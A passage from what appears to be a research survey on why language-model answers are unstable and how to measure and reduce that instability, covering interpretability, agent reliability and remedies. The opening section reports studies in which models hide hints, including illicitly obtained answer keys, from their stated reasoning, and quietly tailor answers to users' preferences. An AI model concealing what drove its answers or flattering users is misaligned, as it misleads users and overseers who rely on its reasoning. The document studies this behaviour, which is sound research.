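| Data tags in the prompt give this option | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

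The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. The expert hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning treats the professor's view as irrelevant. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under one procedure and first under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main results, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

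Some switches may also be accidental. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so an answer could have changed by chance and landed on the hinted option. If 6% of answers change when a question is repeated, and a third of those land on the hinted option, there would be two accidental switches per 100 questions. With the hint about an earlier choice, only about 11 answers per 100 switched, so almost a fifth of those switches could be accidental. In those cases the model would have had no influence to acknowledge, which might explain part of that hint's low acknowledgment rate.

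Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

Models also disclose an influence less often if it comes from a document or a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 open-weight models disputed questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about which side the user preferred, either in the user's message or from a software tool, and as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

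When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it. For every model, such decisions appeared less often with tool results than with user messages, and less often with raw material than with summaries. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

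Some answers may again have matched the preference by coincidence, even though Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which a model took a firm position without the cue. Only 43% to 58% of answers matched, and the share was lowest for raw material from a tool, where the models also disclosed least.

A model can also leave a hint out of its explanation and still describe real reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from tests of three small models. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for option B and then choose B because of them. Both the arguments and the hint would be causes of the answer, but the explanation would include only the arguments.

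*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether the written reasoning determines the answer from whether it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. The hint test checks only whether the reasoning is complete. To find out whether the reasoning has any effect, researchers can alter it and see whether the answer changes.

### Do features inside the network recur?

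Other researchers look for the cause in the network's internal vectors. These are hard to read directly, because a single number in a vector usually plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ z(i) · e(i)

Here e(i) is the direction that represents feature i, z(i) is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. For any one vector, nearly all the z(i) are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary until a few features are enough to reproduce each vector closely. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as complaints about refunds.

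Training the autoencoder again on the same data can produce different features, which suggests that these features aren't the model's real building blocks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that they shared 30% of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the vectors rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

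Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, though most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so 30% and 75% aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues also counted two features as the same if their directions were up to about 46 degrees apart, so matching features could still differ considerably.

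Removing the features that rarely recurred damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The less stable features often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Together, though, they covered much the same region of the vector space in every run, just as two people can use different pairs of directions to locate a place on the same map. A feature that disappears after retraining may therefore reflect something real that the new autoencoder divides up differently.

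A plausible label for a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders produced features with sensible labels even when the language model had random weights and so had learned nothing.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A circuit is a group of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network, for example by switching off the components and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

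*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough that every possible circuit could be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour without errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that real language models also had alternative groups of neurons that could do the same job. These alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

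Explanations can miss a cause when a model has redundant parts. Suppose two groups of neurons detect deadlines, and either is enough for the model to label a complaint urgent. Switching off one group doesn't change the label, so a researcher could conclude that the group does nothing. The researcher would have to switch off both to see that the label depends on them.

The result also depends on how the researcher switches a neuron off. The study of real models compared setting a neuron's output to zero with replacing it with the neuron's output on another input, and the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Shapley values have a similar problem because they depend on how the researcher defines a missing feature.

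### Are conflicting explanations useless?

Conflicting explanations can still be useful, and agreement between them can be informative. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the explanations of equally accurate models on data whose true structure was known. The more the explanations agreed, the closer they tended to be to the truth, with correlations of up to 0.79 for SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) and 0.70 for LIME.

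Explanations of different models can also agree because of the method used to produce them. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME gave the same top feature for all 27 equally good models of wine quality, while SHAP showed more variation between models. The study takes LIME's result as a sign that the models rely on the same feature, but LIME's simple linear formulas may have missed differences between them.

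Experiments can rule out some explanations even if they can't establish a single correct one. In the toy sorter, the score for a message with money but no deadline identifies the rule unless it is "use d" or "multiply", which give it the same score. Testing a message with a deadline but no money separates those two.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) used the same approach on real language models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the names "max" and "min" must have contributed to the error. The experiment doesn't show how the names had this effect inside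 the network.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal vectors help to predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, and did no better with a sparse autoencoder or either of two other tools than with the transcript alone. The tools often picked up both the edited concept and the behaviour but almost never showed that one caused the other. The researchers excluded tools that intervene on the network, because these could come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore counts against reading features passively but not against using them to choose an intervention.

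Some changes may be impossible to explain in useful terms. Karvonen and colleagues excluded behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason after small edits, such as a story's main character being called Anna instead of Sarah, because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict them. Near ties are similarly hard to explain, because a rounding error can change a complaint's label from urgent to routine while each feature's score stays almost the same. The scores can show the customer why the complaint was borderline, but not why it was labelled routine.

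## What reduces the instability, and do better models remove it?

Newer AI models are more accurate than older ones, but they aren't much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues measured accuracy and reliability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Two years of small gains

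The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical settings. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

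The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability reflects how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

One part of the consistency score is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then

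outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

This is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. It equals twice the pairwise agreement, minus 1. At a 90% success rate, two attempts have the same outcome 82% of the time, and 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks, so two agents with the same accuracy can get very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second because that agent could fail any task.

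Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Smaller models may also score well because failing a task every time counts as consistent.

The scoring makes progress look smaller than it was. With only five attempts per task, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × the true value, so an agent with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, and differences between models shrink by a fifth. Most models were also already close to the maximum on two of the three parts of robustness, so the overall score had little room to rise.

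The robustness scores can also miss instability. The paraphrase score divides accuracy with paraphrased instructions by accuracy with the original ones and is capped at 1, so gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

Small inconsistencies matter more in long tasks. If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. Outcome consistency is 0.96 for one step but only 0.40 for the whole task. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent may correct an earlier mistake or compound it.

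Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that is always right, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. On easier tasks, some recent models give the same answer almost every time, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in the option-order experiment.

### When reasoning helps and when it doesn't

Reasoning before answering made exam answers much steadier in the pseudo-word experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but it usually made answers to personality questionnaires less steady. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked 29 models to rate statements such as "Is depressed, blue" on a scale from 1 to 5. For most models, they put the statements in 250 different orders and measured how much each statement's rating varied.

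Ratings from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models varied more when the models reasoned for longer. Among Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models, ratings also varied more in the versions that reasoned than in those that didn't. Although their ratings varied more, the models that reasoned generally gave each rating a higher probability.

Tosato and colleagues attribute the extra variation to the different justifications a model writes in different runs. Suppose a model that answers directly gives a rating of 4 in 90% of runs and 3 in the rest. If it reasons first, its reasoning might support 4 in 70% of runs and 3 in the rest, and the model might then give the supported rating with near certainty. Each rating looks more certain, but two runs agree only 58% of the time, compared with 82% when the model answers directly.

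Arithmetic is different because each problem has a right answer that all valid arguments reach, whereas questions about a model's personality have no such answer. Other results fit this explanation, although the comparison is indirect because the studies used different models and measures. Reasoning helped GPT-4.1 less with recalling facts than with exam questions, and it raised the flip rate in four of the five models that rated the urgency of emergency cases.

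Sampling may also explain part of the result. Tosato and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for the reasoning comparison, so each token was a random choice. Reasoning adds many such choices to the very few that a direct rating involves.

Larger models gave steadier ratings, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3. Tosato and colleagues take this as a sign that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small variation, since the standard deviation is already 0.3 if a tenth of the ratings are one point higher than the rest.

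### Averaging over prompts and voting over samples

Some remedies address a single source of instability. Deterministic computation makes identical runs produce the same output, clarifying questions resolve unclear requests, and specification curves show how much a result depends on the choices made in the analysis. Other methods try to make the answers themselves more stable.

The company with the complaint sorter could write its instruction in several ways, run every message under each wording, and average the probabilities of "urgent". Suppose the probability for one message has a standard deviation of 0.10 across wordings, and the effects of the wordings are independent. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.05 with four wordings and 0.025 with 16. That is small enough to keep the label stable for a message whose long-run average is 0.8, but a message with a long-run average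 of 0.51 would still be labeled "routine" under about a third of all sets of 16 wordings.

Averaging has an advantage over searching for the best single prompt, because the best prompt differs from item to item. Sadrieh (2026), in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures this with an interaction fraction:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst prompts' average scores) / (average gap between the best and worst prompts on each item)

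Suppose prompt A is right about one complaint and wrong about another, while prompt B does the reverse. Both prompts score 50%, even though their results differ on both complaints. The interaction fraction, which is the share of variation on individual items that does not show up in the prompts' average scores, is therefore 100%. Across four small models and 11 sets of questions, the fraction averaged 54%.

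Averaging over ten prompts takes ten times as much computation. Sadrieh notes that it also leaves the model unchanged, so the sensitivity returns when the company stops averaging. Steadier answers also aren't necessarily more accurate. GPT-4o scored the same on competition mathematics with a majority vote across paraphrases as it did with the original wordings.

The company could also keep one prompt, sample several answers and use the most common one. The table shows how often this vote gives the right label, assuming the samples are independent and the correct label is "urgent".

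| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of 5 samples is right | Majority of 25 samples is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting across repeated samples amplifies whichever label the model already gives most often. If that label leads by a fair margin, the result becomes almost constant, but a near tie takes many samples to settle. If the most common label is wrong, voting makes the right one rarer, and the result looks more trustworthy because it changes less.

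Voting over samples also doesn't deal with the effect of wording, because all the samples start from the same version of the message. Faghih and colleagues found that the effect of wording was usually larger than the effect of repetition.

### Voting across models

Different models may make different mistakes, so a vote between them can correct errors that one model would repeat. Suppose three models each label 80% of messages correctly and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

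0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three models are each right on 80% of messages and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 89.6%. If the models share every error, the vote stays at 80%. Real models are probably somewhere between these cases. For example, if all three are wrong together on 10% of messages and make independent errors on the rest, with each still right on 80% overall, the vote is right on 86.9%.

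Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the overlap between models' errors varies widely. Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 14B. Irrelevant text also affected different questions in different models, so a vote among models should help against this instability. But Singh and Castillo's 78 models for predicting reoffending made largely the same errors, and Gao and Xiao's OpenAI agents would have voted almost unanimously on how to measure trading volume.

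These results don't give a general rate of shared errors, partly because the tasks differ. When a question has many possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. A complaint sorter has only two labels, so two models that are both wrong always agree. This makes voting less useful for the sorter than the 9.6% figure might suggest.

The company can use its own labeled messages to measure how often the models make the same errors. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of messages should both be wrong on about 4% if their errors are independent. If both are wrong on the same 12%, a third model of the same kind will probably add little.

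Running three models costs about three times as much as running one, and an update to any of them can change the result. A vote also can't correct a misreading that all three share.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can also abstain on uncertain cases and leave them to a person. This takes staff time and doesn't change the model itself. The benefit depends on whether the system can identify which cases are difficult.

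Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have become better calibrated, so their stated confidence is closer to their actual rate of success. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to hand over. Models have become better at giving successes higher confidence than failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than older ones.

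Confidence is also a weak guide to which answers will change. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) gave a small medical model several wordings of an instruction to judge whether a patient's record contained the information needed for a doctor's request. Answers with higher confidence, measured by margin, were more stable, but the correlation was only 0.20 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A rule that abstains only when the model is unsure would therefore miss many unstable answers.

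The company could instead pass a message to a person whenever its label differs between wordings, much as the medical ensembles left a scan to a doctor when their models disagreed. More wordings would catch more unstable messages, but not the ones the model mislabels every time.

### Choosing a prompt for stability

Developers usually adjust a prompt until it gives accurate results on test cases. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried to make prompts both accurate and stable. They gave each prompt the score

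score = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

The flip rate is the share of labels that change when the prompt is paraphrased. In each round, the software tests the current prompt and three paraphrases of it, and collects the items that the model got wrong or labeled inconsistently. A language model then uses these failures to propose new prompts. If the best new prompt scores higher than the current one, the next round starts from it.

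The researchers compared this with a search that considered only accuracy, using three models and three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a record supports a request, to judge whether an answer about a record is correct, and to identify the type of multiple sclerosis that a doctor's notes describe. Each cell gives the result of the accuracy-only search, followed by that of the joint search.

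| Task | Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported request** | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% → 78.7% | 7.8% → 4.7% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.3% → 52.7% | 30.9% → 3.6% |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 65.3% → 64.7% | 24.9% → 24.2% |
| **Correct answer** | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 1.8% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7% → 57.3% | 22.9% → 16.9% |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 58.0% → 53.3% | 45.3% → 26.2% |
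| **Type of multiple sclerosis** | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 7.3% → 8.2% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% → 68.0% | 22.0% → 19.6% |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% → 88.0% | 17.1% → 15.6% |

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine cases, and accuracy fell in seven. On average, the flip rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4% and accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%. The paper calls the loss of accuracy modest, but a hospital might not want to give up almost four correct labels in every hundred for answers that depend less on the wording of its prompt.

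The largest improvement is also the most doubtful. Llama 4 Maverick's flip rate on supported requests fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy on a question with only two possible answers fell to 52.7%. The published figures don't rule out that the prompt made the model answer "yes" to nearly everything, which would also produce a very low flip rate.

The experiment was small, with 50 items per task, three paraphrases and three repetitions of each search. The final scores also appear to come from the same items the software used to choose the prompts, which would make the scores somewhat too favorable. All four researchers work for Century Health, a company that uses such a system to extract information from medical records.

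The method needs no access to the model's weights, and once the search is over, each message costs no more to process than before. But the company would have to repeat the search for every new task and probably for every new model. The method also paraphrases only the company's instruction, not the input. Differences in how the instruction is worded matter when several hospitals write their own prompts for one model. A company can avoid them by keeping a single prompt, but its customers will still word their complaints in different ways.

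### Training a model to ignore wording

A developer who can change a model's weights can train it on many wordings of each question, but Sadrieh found that these wordings partly conflict. During training, each wording produces a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the error. For 57% of the weights in a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

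Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, tries to prevent this cancellation. It discards the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or negative values have the larger total size and averages only the values with that sign. Suppose four wordings give one weight the values 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The ordinary average is 0.1, while Prompt-TIES drops the two negative values and uses 0.35.

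The experiment trained four models on up to 48 sets of questions and tested them on 11 others, with 5 to 15 wordings per question. The main score compares the words of each answer with those of a reference answer. Sadrieh measured instability as the variance of this score across the wordings of a question. When answers are scored simply as right or wrong, the variance is 0.25 if half of the wordings produce a right answer, 0.09 if 90% do, and 0 if all or none do.

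The table compares ordinary training on randomly mixed wordings with Prompt-TIES. In the last column, the model only had to give the correct option a higher probability than the others.

| Model | Average score | Variance across wordings, written answers | Variance across wordings, choice of option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.2 → 50.0 | 0.114 → 0.067 | 0.165 → 0.151 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8 → 54.1 | 0.124 → 0.056 | 0.064 → 0.063 |
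| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 → 64.3 | 0.031 → 0.026 | 0.154 → 0.149 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.9 → 55.0 | 0.033 → 0.034 | 0.057 → 0.058 |

For written answers, Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 41% and 55% in the two small models but slightly lowered their average scores. It had little effect on the two larger models. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and suggests that gradients can't be combined in the same way under LoRA. Sadrieh also advises caution about Qwen3 8B, because the training left its output layer unchanged.

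The improvement almost disappears when the model only has to choose an option. Sadrieh argues that this kind of test hides sensitivity to wording because the model only ranks the answers it is given. But for Llama 3.2 1B, variance was higher on this test than in written answers. Part of the improvement may therefore be in how the models write their answers, not in which answers they prefer. Similarly, Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring had exaggerated prompt sensitivity.

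Model size made a bigger difference than the training method. With ordinary training, the variance of written answers was almost four times as high in the small models as in the large ones. Larger models were still unstable. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for the best and worst wordings differed by about a third of the average score.

Sadrieh also tested two more direct approaches, one of which penalizes a model when its output probabilities differ between wordings. This penalty produced the lowest variance of any method on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. In the Llama models, it made the outputs more alike on the training tasks but not on new ones.

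The other approach pulls together the internal vectors of prompts with the same meaning. When Sadrieh applied it to the end of the prompt in the two small models, the vectors moved much closer together relative to those of other questions, but the answers became no more stable, and one model's average score fell by 4.4 points. In the thesis, models with better-organised vectors tended to score higher, but forcing the vectors into that arrangement didn't produce the same benefit.

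All these methods require access to the weights, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. Prompt-TIES must also store a separate gradient for each wording, so it needs much more memory than ordinary training.

Training for consistency can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained model kept changing its answer. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of the six the same way under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong.

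The thesis's main measure of instability can fall when a model gets worse. It leaves out questions that the model gets wrong under every wording, so that a model gets no credit for failing consistently. But suppose a model answers a question correctly under three of seven wordings, which gives a variance of 0.245. If training makes it wrong under all seven, the question drops out of the calculation and the average variance falls.

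### A test with 200 messages

A company can measure the stability of its complaint sorter without special tools:

1. Collect 200 real messages and have staff agree on the correct label for each.
2. Run every message twice without changing anything. The share of labels that change is the noise floor.
3. Run every message again with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase that a person has checked.
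4. Change a fact in each message so that the correct label changes, and run it once more. A sorter that calls everything "routine" passes the previous step perfectly but fails this one.
5. Save every label, and count losses (from right to wrong) separately from gains (from wrong to right).

If 10 of the 200 labels change after paraphrasing, the flip rate is 5%. The Wilson interval shows how precise this figure is:

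[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of messages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 2.7% to 9.0%. With 40 flips in 800 messages, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 3.7% and 6.7%. If there are no flips in 200 messages, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

A test of this size can detect serious instability but not small differences. Suppose four labels change when the company reruns the same messages and ten others change when it paraphrases them. If rerunning and paraphrasing were equally disruptive, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. The company would need more messages to show that the wording matters. If it used the first 200 messages to choose a prompt, it should test that prompt on new ones.

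The saved labels also show whether a remedy has made errors permanent. Suppose the company retrains its sorter for consistency and tests it under several paraphrases before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right under every wording | 170 | 170 |
| Depends on the wording | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong under every wording | 10 | 22 |

The share of messages whose label depends on the wording has fallen from 10% to 4%. But the sorter now mislabels 12 customers' complaints however the customers phrase them, where it used to label those complaints correctly under some wordings. If the sorter labels wording-dependent messages correctly half of the time, its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%.
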